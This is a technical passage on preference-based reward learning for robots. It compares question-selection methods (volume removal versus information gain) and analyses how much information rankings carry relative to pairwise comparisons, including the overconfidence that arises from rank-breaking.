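The factor $P(q \mid Q, w)$ is the best-of-K formula.

A learner might consider the robot arm's true weights, (−2, −1, 2), and the wrong ones from the earlier example, (−1, −2, 1), equally likely. It can then ask the person to choose between B (high over the box) and D (straight through it). Under the true weights, B's return is higher by 3, so the person picks B with probability 0.953. Under the wrong weights, D's return is higher by 3, so the person picks B with probability 0.047. If the person picks B, the probability of the true weights rises from 50% to 95%.

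In practice the weights are continuous, and their distribution soon becomes too complicated to write down. Bıyık and colleagues represent it with 100 weight vectors drawn with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way to sample from a distribution known only up to a constant factor. They then estimate averages over $w$ by averaging over these samples.

### Volume removal

Finding the best sequence of questions is NP-hard in general, so these methods greedily choose each question as if it were the last. The usual way to score a question was volume removal, which Palan and colleagues also used. It applies Bayes' rule without the final rescaling, so the probabilities of the weight vectors add up to less than one, and the shortfall is the volume removed.

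Write $\bar p_q$ for the probability of answer $q$ averaged over the current distribution. That answer shrinks the total from 1 to $\bar p_q$, and it occurs with probability $\bar p_q$, so the expected volume removed is

$$V(Q) = \sum_q \bar p_q (1 - \bar p_q) = 1 - \sum_q \bar p_q^2.$$

If people never made mistakes, this would measure how many candidates the answer rules out. But when answers are noisy, the total can also shrink without ruling anything out. The worst case is a question that shows the same trajectory K times, and Bıyık and colleagues proved that such a question has the highest possible score. The proof takes two steps. Since the $\bar p_q$ add up to one,

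$$\sum_q \Big(\bar p_q - \frac{1}{K}\Big)^2 = \sum_q \bar p_q^2 - \frac{1}{K} \ge 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad V(Q) \le 1 - \frac{1}{K}.$$

With K identical trajectories, every answer has probability 1/K whatever the weights are, so $V(Q)$ equals this upper limit. Yet the answer multiplies the probability of every weight vector by the same 1/K, and rescaling restores the distribution exactly as it was. (The published proof squares the probabilities before averaging them over $w$, which doesn't match the formula the algorithm uses, but the limit is the same either way.)

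Volume removal had nevertheless worked in earlier experiments. Bıyık and colleagues explain that the search for the highest-scoring question tends to get stuck at a lower-scoring one, which may be more useful. Even so, the questions could be hard to judge. Bıyık reports that one participant in Palan and colleagues' study with the physical robot found it tricky to work out what they were being asked in the comparisons.

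### Subtracting the person's uncertainty

Bıyık and colleagues replace volume removal with information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty about the weights. They measure uncertainty by entropy, $H = -\sum p \log_2 p$, in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain outcome has none. The information gain is the entropy of the weights before the answer minus the expected entropy after it, and Bayes' rule lets us turn this around:

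$$
\begin{aligned}
I(w; q) &= H(w) - \mathbb{E}_q\, H(w \mid q) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{P(w \mid q)}{P(w)}\right] \\
&= \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{P(q \mid w)}{\bar p_q}\right] = H(q) - \mathbb{E}_w\, H(q \mid w).
\end{aligned}
$$

In the last expression, $H(q)$ is the learner's uncertainty about what the person will say. The term after it is the person's own uncertainty, or how unpredictable the answer would be to someone who knew the weights. A good question is therefore one that the person can answer reliably but whose answer the learner can't predict.

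The table compares three questions for the arm, with the same two weight vectors, equally likely.

| Question | Picks the first, true weights | Picks the first, other weights | Learner's uncertainty (bits) | Person's uncertainty (bits) | Information gain (bits) | Volume removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or a copy of A | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.500 |
| A or C | 0.881 | 0.731 | 0.710 | 0.684 | 0.026 | 0.313 |
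| B or D | 0.953 | 0.047 | 1 | 0.275 | 0.725 | 0.500 |

Volume removal scores the useless question about two copies of A as highly as the question about B and D. Information gain scores the question about B and D higher, because the person has a clear preference between B and D but can only guess between the copies. The question about A and C is reasonably easy too, but both sets of weights favour A, so the answer gives little evidence about which set is right.

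The original definition gives the same 0.725 bits for B or D. Before the answer, the two weight vectors are equally likely, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. After either answer, one of them has probability 0.953, which leaves 0.275 bits.

Information gain takes about as much computation as volume removal, since both need the probability of each of the K answers under each sampled weight vector. With two trajectories and 100 samples, that is 200 probabilities per question.

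### When the two look about equal

Bıyık and colleagues model the "About Equal" answer with a threshold $\delta$ for the smallest difference the person can perceive. If $x$ is the return of the first trajectory minus that of the second, the three answers have probabilities

$$P(\text{first}) = \sigma(x - \delta), \qquad P(\text{second}) = \sigma(-x - \delta),$$

$$P(\text{equal}) = (e^{2\delta} - 1)\, P(\text{first})\, P(\text{second}).$$

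These probabilities add up to one. The formulas can be read as describing a person who perceives the difference $x$ with some random error and says "About Equal" whenever the perceived difference is smaller than $\delta$ in either direction. With $\delta = 0$, the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. The table uses $\delta = 1$, the value in Bıyık and colleagues' simulations.

| Difference in return | Picks the better | "About Equal" | Picks the worse |
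|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.269 | 0.462 | 0.269 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.381 | 0.119 |
| 3 | 0.881 | 0.101 | 0.018 |

The extra answer mainly replaces mistakes. When the person compares B with D, it lowers the chance of picking the worse one from 0.047 to 0.018 and raises the information gain from 0.725 to 0.772 bits.

It also helps volume removal. Two copies of A no longer have the highest possible score, because the three answers are not equally likely. But if the threshold is $\delta = \log 2$, or about 0.69, a person looking at two copies would give each answer with probability one third, and this useless question would again have the highest possible score.

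A real person's threshold is unknown, so Bıyık and colleagues also tested a learner that estimates $\delta$ along with the weights. For 100 simulated users with thresholds between 0 and 2, this learner was slower than one that knew the threshold but still faster than one without the "About Equal" answer. When they discarded the "About Equal" answers instead of learning from them, learning slowed in three of four tasks, so these answers provide useful information besides preventing mistakes.

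### When to stop asking

Every question takes up some of the person's time, so Bıyık and colleagues give each question a cost $c(Q)$, in the same units as information. The learner chooses the question with the largest $I(w; q) - c(Q)$ and stops asking when this difference is negative for every question. If $c(Q)$ is 0.1 bits for every question, it would be worth asking about B and D but not about A and C.

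The argument for stopping at that point is that answers overlap in the information they give. A set of questions fixed in advance gives at most the sum of the information each would give alone. So if no single question is now worth the effort of answering it, no fixed list can be worth the total effort.

But the learner picks each question after receiving the previous answer, rather than working from a fixed list. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one question yields 1 bit at a cost of 1.2, and two possible follow-ups each yield 0.5 bits at a cost of 0.6. No question is worth asking alone. But if the first answer shows which follow-up the person can answer reliably, that follow-up may yield a full bit. Together, the two questions would then yield 2 bits at a cost of 1.8. The rule would stop too early here, so it is better to treat it as a sensible heuristic than as the optimal rule that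 the paper's theorem describes.

The same gap undermines a guarantee for greedy selection. The 2019 paper stated that greedy questions gather at least a share $1 - \epsilon$ of the information in the best sequence if the learner may ask $\log(1/\epsilon)$ times as many. Guaranteeing 90% of the information would then take 2.3 times as many questions. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues withdrew this claim in the journal article because information gain is not "adaptive submodular", meaning that a question can become more valuable after an earlier answer, as the follow-up did in the example. Volume removal has a guarantee of this kind, but only for the volume it removes, which is a poor measure of how well the learner knows the weights.

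In their simulations, Bıyık and colleagues gave a lower cost to questions in which one feature differs much more than the rest, because such questions may be easier to interpret. They tuned the cost on 100 simulated users so that the rule would stop the questioning at about the point where learning levelled off. On 100 new simulated users, the rule stopped with a nearly optimal total of information minus cost. The user studies did not test the rule, and a designer with real users would still have to decide how many bits of information justify a minute of someone's time.

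### Tests with simulated and real people

The simulations covered four tasks: a simple linear system, the Driver task, a robot that tosses an object into baskets (Tosser), and a version of the arm task (Fetch). In each task, 100 simulated users with random reward weights compared pairs of trajectories. To save time, the learner chose from 500,000 randomly generated pairs instead of designing new trajectories for every question.

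In all four tasks, the learner found the weights faster when it chose questions by information gain than by volume removal, with or without the "About Equal" answer. Simulated users also made fewer mistakes on the information gain questions than on the volume removal ones, especially early on, though only slightly fewer than on randomly chosen pairs. Bıyık and colleagues let the learner design its own trajectories in every task except Fetch, and information gain again did better than volume removal.

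They then recruited 15 people for Driver and Tosser and 12 for a physical Fetch robot. Participants first ranked the task's features, which were described in plain language. This ranking, the only one they gave, was meant to keep their preferences consistent. In each task they answered 30 pairwise questions in random order, 15 from each method, without knowing which method had produced which question.

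| Measure | Driver | Tosser | Physical Fetch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions easier to answer (7-point scale) | Yes, p < 0.005 | Yes, p < 0.005 | Yes, p < 0.005 |
| Fewer pairs that looked the same | Yes, p < 0.05 | Yes, p < 0.005 | Not significant |
| Final trajectory closer to the person's preferences | Yes, p < 0.05 | Yes, p < 0.05 | Not tested |

Here "yes" means the result favoured information gain. For the last row, participants watched one trajectory optimised for each learned reward and said which suited them better. Bıyık and colleagues left the physical robot out of this test because computing its best trajectory would have taken too long.

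The ratings matter because the method treats a question as easy if its answer is predictable, and people might have found questions difficult for other reasons. Participants also noticed the benefit in the final behaviour, which is more convincing than a better match between simulated weights. But they had no "About Equal" button, so only simulations support its advantages. The studies also compared information gain only with volume removal, which has a known flaw. They support choosing pairs carefully, but they can't show whether 15 well-chosen pairs are better than a few rankings that take the same time.

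When a learner uses a demonstration and a single comparison, the demonstration should come first, because the learner can then still ask whatever it would have asked without it, and may find a better question. In Bıyık, Losey and colleagues' simulations with 15 comparisons, learning was consistently faster when the demonstration came first, but the differences were small.

### What the method takes for granted

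The preference for easy questions comes entirely from the model of the person's mistakes. Suppose two equally likely weight vectors favour opposite trajectories, each by a reward difference of only 0.5. With the inverse temperature $\beta$ at 1, the person answers correctly 62% of the time, and the question yields 0.044 bits. If the learner incorrectly used $\beta = 10$, it would predict 99% accuracy and a yield of 0.942 bits, which is more than the question about B and D yields at $\beta = 1$. For a person who never errs, the second term of the formula is zero, and the learner again splits the possibilities in half, as with 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second. Bıyık and colleagues list their reliance on this model of mistakes as a limitation and suggest fitting it to each user.

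Results from *The Green Choice* suggest that people's consistency is harder to learn than their preferences. With simulated travellers and questions chosen by volume removal, the ratios between the weights were accurate within 20 questions, but the overall size of the weights, which reflects how consistent the person is, took longer to settle. The 21 real participants then chose routes on five new road networks. In four of them, the total flow of cars was within 4% of the prediction. In the fifth, which had short roads, most people preferred to walk, and the flow was 1.04 cars per second instead of the predicted 1.66. Bıyık, Lazar and colleagues attribute this error to the learned rewards, which gave the wrong choice probabilities.

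The method also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. If the person cares about something outside those features, the learner will ask increasingly fine questions about the wrong ones. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues point to their later work with Gaussian processes, which can represent non-linear rewards but may be difficult to combine with demonstrations.

Two sets of reward weights may lead to the same best policy, and then there is no need to tell them apart. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) therefore proposes choosing questions by how much they reveal about which policy is best. In its introductory example, this takes two questions instead of four.

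Easy questions may also lead people to think the robot hasn't understood what it has in fact learned, a finding that Bıyık, Losey and colleagues attribute to Habibian and colleagues (2021). This is plausible for a question like B or D, where one option is a trajectory the person may feel they have already ruled out.

### Choosing a ranking question

Information gain works for rankings too, and *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* uses it to choose which six trajectories to show. The formula stays the same, but the answer $q$ is now one of K! orders instead of one of K trajectories. With 100 sampled weight vectors, scoring one pairwise question requires computing 200 probabilities. Scoring one ranking question requires 72,000 for six trajectories and about 363 million for ten. The learner has to repeat this for many candidate questions before it asks one.

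Myers and colleagues avoid the sum over all orders by simulating answers. They draw $N$ samples $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_N$ of the unknown weights and group shares. For each $\theta_i$ they simulate one ranking $x_i$, which is easy because Plackett–Luce builds a ranking one choice at a time. The information gain is then approximately

$$I \approx \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log_2 \frac{P(x_i \mid Q, \theta_i)}{\frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} P(x_i \mid Q, \theta_j)}.$$

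Each term compares how likely the simulated ranking is under the sample that produced it with how likely it is on average across all the samples. If the samples all predict similar rankings, the ratios are close to one and the question has little value.

Simulating one ranking for each of $N$ samples requires $N^2$ ranking probabilities, or 10,000 for 100 samples, regardless of how many orders are possible. The full sum requires only 2,400 for four trajectories, so simulation saves computation only from about five trajectories upward. It also gives a noisier score, because each sample contributes a single simulated ranking.

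Rankings also offer far more questions to choose from than pairwise comparisons. A collection of 1,000 recordings, like the one Myers and colleagues used for Lunar Lander, contains 499,500 pairs, which a computer can score in full, but about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ sets of six, which are too many to score. Myers and colleagues search these sets by simulated annealing, which makes random changes to a set and sometimes accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck. The search may miss the best set, and even the best set would be the best choice only for the next question, since greedy selection has no guarantee for rankings either.

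## How much more a ranking tells than a comparison

Under the Plackett–Luce model, a ranking of six recordings of the arm gives about as much information as seven pairwise comparisons, even though it puts all 15 pairs in order. This affects the choice between the two formats. It also affects any learner that breaks rankings into pairs, because counting the pairs as 15 separate comparisons makes the learner's estimates look far more certain than they are.

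### Pairs, bits and statistical information

A ranking of K trajectories contains K(K−1)/2 pairwise comparisons, but counting them overstates how much the ranking tells, because many of them follow from others. In a ranking of six trajectories, the five comparisons between neighbours determine the other ten.

The information in a ranking can also be measured in bits. If the person never makes a mistake and the learner considers all 720 orders equally likely, a ranking of six trajectories supplies $\log_2 720 = 9.5$ bits, while a comparison supplies 1 bit. A shared reward function reduces the number of bits in the ranking because it rules out some of the orders. With only two features, for instance, six trajectories have at most 30 orders, since each of the 15 pairs changes places twice as the weight vector turns through a full circle. The ranking can then supply at most 4.9 bits.

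Unlike the previous two measures, Fisher information allows for mistakes. It describes how precisely noisy answers determine an unknown number, and it adds up over independent answers. With many answers, the variance of the maximum likelihood estimate is close to one divided by the total information. If the returns of A and B differ by $x$, one comparison carries information $\sigma(x)(1 - \sigma(x))$ about $x$, which is 1/4 when the two are equally good. A hundred such comparisons carry 25 units, so the estimated difference has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{25} = 0.2$.

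### Adding up the choices

The calculation is simplest if all K trajectories are equally good. Under Plackett–Luce, a ranking is a series of picks, so we can add up the information in each pick.

Suppose $m$ trajectories remain. The logarithm of the probability of picking $\tau_i$ is

$$\log P(\tau_i) = J(\tau_i) - \log \sum_{j=1}^{m} e^{J(\tau_j)}.$$

The information about a single return is minus the second derivative of this expression, which is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the trajectory's chance of being the pick. Here $p = 1/m$. Adding up over the $m$ trajectories gives

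$$m \cdot \frac{1}{m}\Big(1 - \frac{1}{m}\Big) = 1 - \frac{1}{m}.$$

A comparison has $m = 2$ and a total of 1/2. A best-of-K choice has a total of $1 - 1/K$, so it is worth $2(K-1)/K$ comparisons. This is always below 2, however large $K$ is, because the person doesn't rank the trajectories they didn't choose.

A full ranking consists of a pick from K trajectories, then one from K−1, and so on down to two. Each pick depends on the earlier ones only through which trajectories are left, so the information adds up:

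$$\sum_{m=2}^{K} \Big(1 - \frac{1}{m}\Big) = K - H_K, \qquad H_K = 1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1K.$$

Dividing by the 1/2 for a comparison, a full ranking is worth $2(K - H_K)$ comparisons. (Dividing totals is legitimate because equally good trajectories are interchangeable. The ranking therefore spreads its information evenly over the differences between them, as comparisons do if they cover all the pairs equally.)

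The table's column for separate pairs shows how much of the ranking's value remains when the learner uses rank-breaking with equal weights.

| K | Implied pairs | Bits, no mistakes | Full ranking, in comparisons | Fitted as separate pairs | Best-of-K choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.58 | 2.33 | 2.25 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 6 | 4.58 | 3.83 | 3.60 | 1.50 |
| 6 | 15 | 9.49 | 7.10 | 6.43 | 1.67 |
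| 10 | 45 | 21.8 | 14.1 | 12.3 | 1.80 |

*Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (Khetan and Oh, 2016) derives a lower bound on the error of any unbiased estimator based on Plackett–Luce rankings. When people rank everything they see, the bound contains the factor $(K - H_K)/(K - 1)$, the same sum divided by $K - 1$.

Each additional trajectory adds the value of a little less than two comparisons, so a ranking's value grows in proportion to K, while the number of pairs grows with K². The top of the ranking contributes slightly more than its share of that value. Naming the best two of six in order is worth 1.67 + 1.60 = 3.27 comparisons, and naming the best three in order is worth 4.77, or two thirds of the full ranking's value.

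The ranking is worth far fewer than 15 comparisons because, in the sorting account, all five comparisons involving a trajectory share its one error. If the learner could read the six perceived values directly, each value, with its standard Gumbel error, would carry one unit of information about the return. Since only differences between returns matter, the six values together would be worth 2(K−1) = 10 comparisons. The ranking can't contain more information than the values that produced it, and it keeps 71% of that information.

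### Conditions on the exchange rate

The figure of 7.1 assumes that the comparisons are spread evenly over the same six trajectories and that the person's errors are independent from one comparison to the next. Under those assumptions, asking about all 15 pairs separately would give about twice as much information as the ranking, but the person would have to answer 15 questions.

A ranking is worth far fewer comparisons when the compared pairs are chosen carefully. Suppose the six trajectories differ in only one feature, with values 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the unknown weight is close to zero. The information in a comparison is proportional to the squared difference in the feature, which averages 7 over the 15 pairs but is 25 for the two extremes. The ranking is then worth only 7.1 × 7/25 = 2.0 comparisons of the extremes. Choosing the six ranked trajectories equally carefully, with three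 at each end, would raise this to 4.3. Rewards with several unknown weights need comparisons in several directions, so a single pair is not enough.

The value of a ranking also depends on the trajectories' returns. If A, B and C have returns of 2, 1 and 0, the same calculation makes a ranking of three worth about 2.5 evenly spread comparisons, slightly more than the 2.33 for equal returns. Comparing A with C gives little information in this case because the person nearly always prefers A. As the gaps widen, only comparisons between neighbours in the ranking remain informative. If the gaps are equal, a ranking of six eventually gives as much information as comparing each of the 15 pairs once, but a learner that already knew which trajectories were neighbours could get the same information from five comparisons.

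Finally, the figure of 7.1 assumes that the person judges six trajectories as carefully as two. When returns are nearly equal, information is proportional to the square of the inverse temperature $\beta$. If showing six trajectories at once halved $\beta$, the ranking would be worth 7.1/4 = 1.8 comparisons.

The exchange rates are therefore a guide and can't predict the result of a particular experiment. For example, the rate is 2.33 for a ranking of three and 1.60 for a best-of-5 choice, but the two did about equally well in Palan and colleagues' simulations. In those simulations, the trajectories were not equally good, and volume removal selected the questions.

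### The cost of breaking a ranking

*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* describes rank-breaking as keeping the data but discarding the joint structure of the ranking. We can calculate how much that structure adds when the trajectories are equally good.

A fit to separate pairs with equal weights depends only on how many pairs each trajectory wins. In a ranking of K, the trajectory in place $i$ wins K−i pairs. All places are equally likely, so the number of wins has a variance of $(K^2 - 1)/12$. If the same trajectory instead took part in K−1 separate comparisons, its wins would behave like K−1 coin tosses, with a variance of $(K-1)/4$. The ratio is

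$$\frac{(K^2-1)/12}{(K-1)/4} = \frac{K+1}{3}.$$

For six trajectories it is 7/3. One lucky error can lift a mediocre recording past all five others, while five separate comparisons would rarely all go its way. The wins are therefore noisier than the number of pairs suggests, and the K(K−1)/2 pairs are worth only

$$\frac{K(K-1)}{2} \cdot \frac{3}{K+1} = \frac{3K(K-1)}{2(K+1)}$$

separate comparisons. The general variance formula that Zhao and Xia prove for estimators of this kind gives the same answer.

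Rank-breaking keeps 96% of the information in a ranking of three trajectories, 91% for six and 87% for ten, and the share approaches 75% as the number of trajectories grows. With six trajectories, a learner would need about 10% more rankings to make up the loss. That loss is small and the estimates are sound, but the learner becomes too certain of them, which is a more serious problem.

### Counting one answer fifteen times

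A Bayesian learner that treats the 15 pairs as independent counts them as 15 comparisons' worth of evidence, but its estimate is only as precise as 6.43 independent comparisons would make it. The variance it reports is therefore too small by a factor of 7/3. After many rankings, its 95% intervals will contain the true value only about 80% of the time. More rankings don't correct this, because the reported and true variances shrink in proportion.

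The effect can be large even with one ranking. Suppose one reward function gives six recordings returns of 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, and another gives them the same returns in reverse order. The learner initially assigns the two functions equal probability, and the person then ranks the recordings from highest to lowest return under the first function.

Under Plackett–Luce, this ranking is $e^3 \approx 20$ times as likely with the first reward function as with the second. If the learner multiplies the 15 pairwise probabilities instead, each pair contributes a factor of $e$ to the power of its difference in return. These differences add up to 7, so the odds become $e^7$, or about 1,100 to 1, and the learner gives the second reward function a probability of 0.09% instead of the correct 4.7%. The log odds, 7 and 3, differ by the same factor of 7/3.

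Such a learner may stop asking questions too early, or give one ranking more weight than a demonstration that should have counted for more. If the 66 pairs in Bayesian REX came from one person's ranking of twelve equally good demonstrations, that ranking would contain only as much information as 18 independent comparisons, and the sampled weights would vary about half as much as they should. The problem is smaller when the returns are far apart, because errors on different pairs then seldom occur together.

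There is a simple remedy. When the person picks a trajectory from the $m$ that remain, the learner can give each of the resulting m−1 comparisons a weight of $2/m$. In a ranking of six, the comparisons of the winner with the other five get a weight of 1/3 each, those of the runner-up with the four below it get 2/5, and the last pair gets 1. The weights add up to

$$\frac53 + \frac85 + \frac32 + \frac43 + 1 = 7.1.$$

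For equally good trajectories, this weighting recovers all the information in the full likelihood and also gives the right level of certainty.

Khetan and Oh proposed nearly the same weights, proportional to $1/(m-1)$, but to improve precision rather than to correct overconfidence. By the calculation above, their weights keep 97% of the information in a ranking of six equally good trajectories. In their simulations, people saw 128 of 1,024 items and ranked their favourites. The weighted pairs were as accurate as the full likelihood, and equally weighted pairs were less accurate.

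A learner with full rankings can use the Plackett–Luce formula instead of breaking each ranking into pairs. For a ranking of K trajectories, the formula has K−1 factors, fewer than the number of pairs, so breaking up the ranking saves no computation. The main reason to do it is that software for pairwise comparisons can use the result directly.

### Which pairs a learner may keep

Designers often keep only some of the pairs, for example the best trajectory against the worst. This can bias the estimates, however much data they collect. The table shows the effect for trajectories A, B and C, whose returns are 2, 1 and 0. Each entry is the share of kept comparisons in which the better trajectory wins.

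| Pairs kept from each ranking | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.881 |
| The best against each of the others | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.881 |
| Neighbours only | 0.697 | 0.717 | 0.806 |
| The best against the worst | 0.860 | 0.766 | 0.953 |
| Each of the others against the worst | 0.821 | 0.741 | 0.929 |

The first two rows agree with the Bradley–Terry model and lead to the right returns. Keeping only pairs that are adjacent in the ranking makes the trajectories look more alike than they are, because a trajectory that clearly beats another tends to rank far above it, and those pairs are dropped. Keeping only the best and the worst makes the trajectories look more different than they are.

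Khetan and Oh credit Azari Soufiani and colleagues with the general rule for breaking a ranking into pairwise comparisons. For each place in the ranking, the learner must compare the trajectory there either with every trajectory below it, all with the same weight, or with none of them. Weights may differ between places. An estimator that follows this rule is consistent, meaning it converges to the true returns as the number of rankings grows, because Luce's choice axiom holds at every pick. Zhao and Xia proved that, for estimators that fit pairwise likelihoods, no other way of breaking Plackett–Luce rankings is consistent.

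T-REX's practice of using every pair with equal weight satisfies the rule if the person has ranked everything, but may not with partial rankings. Suppose a person sorts A, B, C and D into a good half and a bad half. This settles four pairs, but no trajectory is ranked against all three of the others, so the rule doesn't allow the learner to use any of the four pairs as separate comparisons. The same is true when the person names only the worst of three, which gives the last row of the table.

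The full likelihood remains correct in these cases, but it can be slow to compute. In Khetan and Oh's example, a person identifies the item in place $p$ and which items belong above it, without ordering them. The likelihood is then a sum over $(p-1)!$ possible orders, or 362,880 for the tenth place. Breaking the answer into pairs avoids the sum, but their bounds suggest that it increases the squared error by roughly a factor of $p$. For the small questions typical of reward learning, the exact sum is usually practical to compute, since sorting four trajectories into halves, for example, involves only four orders.

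The best weights also depend on the distribution of the person's errors. Zhao and Xia showed that if the errors are normal instead of Gumbel, the only consistent way to break a ranking into pairs is to keep every pair with equal weight. The weights that recover the lost information under Plackett–Luce would then bias the result. Equal weights are therefore safer when the designer is unsure of the distribution, provided that the formula for the pairs matches the errors and the learner doesn't count every pair as a full answer.

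### Guarantees for estimating the reward

The calculation so far applies to equally good trajectories and large amounts of data. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) gives guarantees for more general returns. Its setting is modelled on InstructGPT, a language model whose developers asked people to rank several responses to a prompt and trained a reward model on all the pairs in each ranking.

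Zhu and colleagues' theorems assume that the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, that the weights are bounded, that people follow Plackett–Luce, and that $K$ is small. Then both the full likelihood and the likelihood of the pairs lead to the right weights. With $n$ rankings, the error of either estimate shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$, so halving it takes four times as many rankings. They measure error only in directions that the compared items cover, because rankings can't reveal the weight of a feature that has the same value in every item.

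They also show that the full likelihood is asymptotically more efficient, meaning that its estimates vary less once there is enough data. This follows from a general property of maximum likelihood when the model is correct. (The information matrix they print for the full likelihood counts each pair twice. For a single comparison of equally good items it would give 1/2 instead of 1/4.)

Their simulations support this. With three random features and between 10 and 500 rankings, both estimates converged, and the full likelihood had the smaller error as the data grew. The difference in error was larger for rankings of nine items than for rankings of four. This is consistent with the calculation for equally good trajectories, in which rank-breaking keeps 94% of the information for rankings of four and 88% for rankings of nine.

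Zhao and Xia compared the methods on rankings of ten items whose returns were spread over a range of 5. With many rankings, a fast approximation to the full likelihood was the most accurate. Khetan and Oh's weighted pairs were the least accurate but the quickest to compute. A method that gave more weight to pairs of similar items fell between them in both accuracy and speed.

A good estimate of the reward doesn't guarantee a good policy. Zhu and colleagues constructed a problem with four possible actions in which a policy that maximises the estimated reward falls short of the best one by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons the learner collects, because the policy can choose an action that the data hardly cover. A pessimistic learner, which scores each action by the low end of its plausible rewards, avoids this failure, and its shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$,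 where $n$ is the number of comparisons. Pessimism depends on measuring the uncertainty of the estimates correctly, so a learner that treats one ranking as 15 separate answers would not be pessimistic enough.

### Gains that grow with the size of the ranking

For a while, the published error bounds grew with the length of the ranking, K, which seemed to suggest that longer rankings were worse. Zhu and colleagues' bound for the full likelihood grows with the square of K, though they say this probably reflects a loose proof. The bounds in two later analyses by other researchers grew with the cube of K.

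Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, proved the first bound of this kind that improves with K. In each of $T$ rounds, their learner receives a prompt or other context, picks a set of up to K actions whose rewards it is most uncertain about, and gets a ranking of them. The reward is again a weighted sum of $d$ known features, and the rankings follow Plackett–Luce. If every set contains K actions, the policy's shortfall is at most of order

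$$\frac{d}{\sqrt{KT}},$$

leaving out logarithmic factors. Reaching a given shortfall therefore takes a number of rankings proportional to 1/K. This agrees with the information calculation, in which the value of a ranking grows roughly as 2K.

Lee and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee a shortfall below the order of $d/(K\sqrt{T})$. The two bounds differ by a factor of $\sqrt{K}$, so a better algorithm might gain more from long rankings. This seems unlikely, because the information calculation gives only a linear gain even with well-chosen trajectories.

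In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the version that breaks rankings into pairs did better than the version that uses the full likelihood. This doesn't contradict Zhu and colleagues, who compare two estimates that each fit all the data exactly. Lee and colleagues' algorithm makes quick, approximate updates after every round, one for each pair in the pairwise version and one for each pick in the full-likelihood version. The two versions also choose their questions differently. The pairwise version can score a candidate set exactly, while the full-likelihood version has to approximate an average over possible rankings. The pairwise version's advantage may come from the way it updates or the way it chooses questions.

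### Full rankings and favourites

Longer lists help much less when people pick only their favourite. Saha and Gopalan (2019), in *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model*, study how to find the best of $n$ items by showing people $k$ at a time. If the items are nearly equal, increasing $k$ doesn't improve the order of their bound on the number of questions. This fits the calculation that, when trajectories are equally good, a best-of-K choice is always worth less than two pairwise comparisons. If one item is far better than the rest, larger sets help because each choice of that item is evidence that it is better than all $k-1$ other items shown.

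Asking people to name the best $m$ items in order reduces the number of questions by a factor of $m$, and Saha and Gopalan prove that this rate is optimal. Their algorithm achieves it through rank-breaking, which counts each named item's wins over the items below it, as the consistency rule allows.

Putting all the items in order is harder than finding the best one. *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli, 2026) compares full rankings with favourites as feedback for this harder task. Every question shows the same $k$ items, and the learner may misorder two of them only if their returns differ by less than $\varepsilon$. The errors can follow any log-concave distribution, such as the normal or the Gumbel, as long as the learner knows an upper limit $V$ on their variance.

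Leaving out logarithmic factors, the number of questions needed in the worst case is of order

$$\frac{V}{\varepsilon^2} \ \text{ with full rankings,} \qquad \frac{V}{P_{\min}\,\varepsilon^2} \ \text{ with favourites only,}$$

where $P_{\min}$ is the probability that the least popular item wins. Alovisetti and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better than these rates in general.

The number of full rankings needed grows only logarithmically with the number of items, $k$. Separate comparisons cover two items at a time, so the number needed would have to grow at least in proportion to $k$. Using rankings therefore again reduces the number needed by a factor of roughly $k$. The algorithm that achieves this rate uses rank-breaking, but it isn't overconfident, because it scores each pair by how often one item beats the other across separate rankings and never treats the pairs within one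 ranking as independent evidence.

When the learner sees only the favourite from each question, the items at the bottom of the list are the hardest to place. Six equally good items each win one question in six. If their returns are instead 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, with standard Gumbel errors, the worst item wins only one question in 234, and the learner needs such wins to find out where it belongs. An earlier result for Plackett–Luce has no term for this difficulty. Alovisetti and colleagues attribute this to a different definition of success. The earlier result measures mistakes on the scale of $e^J$, where all poor items have values near zero and their order hardly matters.

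Reward learning can avoid some of this difficulty because trajectories share a reward function, whereas the theorem gives each item its own return. If the learner can infer the weight on distance to the box from favourites among good trajectories, it can also order the bad trajectories that differ in that feature. But if a feature varies only among bad trajectories, such as whether the spoon goes behind the patient's head, the learner could rarely infer its weight from favourites. A full ranking would provide the missing judgement each time.

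## What a ranking costs the person who gives it

A ranking of six trajectories gives about as much information as 7.1 pairwise comparisons, so it saves effort only if the person can produce it faster than they could make seven separate comparisons. The person spends part of that time watching the trajectories and part deciding which are better.

### Watching and judging

A person who ranks six trajectories watches only those six, while seven comparisons of fresh pairs require watching 14, but the ranking takes more judgements. A full order of six trajectories contains 9.5 bits of information and a two-way judgement gives at most one bit, so no method can guarantee to sort them in fewer than 10 judgements. Binary insertion, which places the trajectories one at a time into a sorted list, takes 9.7 judgements on average and 11 at most.

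Suppose that watching a trajectory takes $w$ seconds and a judgement takes $j$ seconds. The ranking takes $6w + 9.7j$ seconds and the equivalent comparisons take $14.2w + 7.1j$, so the ranking is faster if $w$ is more than $0.32j$. The table gives the same calculation for rankings of other sizes, and its last column shows the break-even ratio $w/j$.

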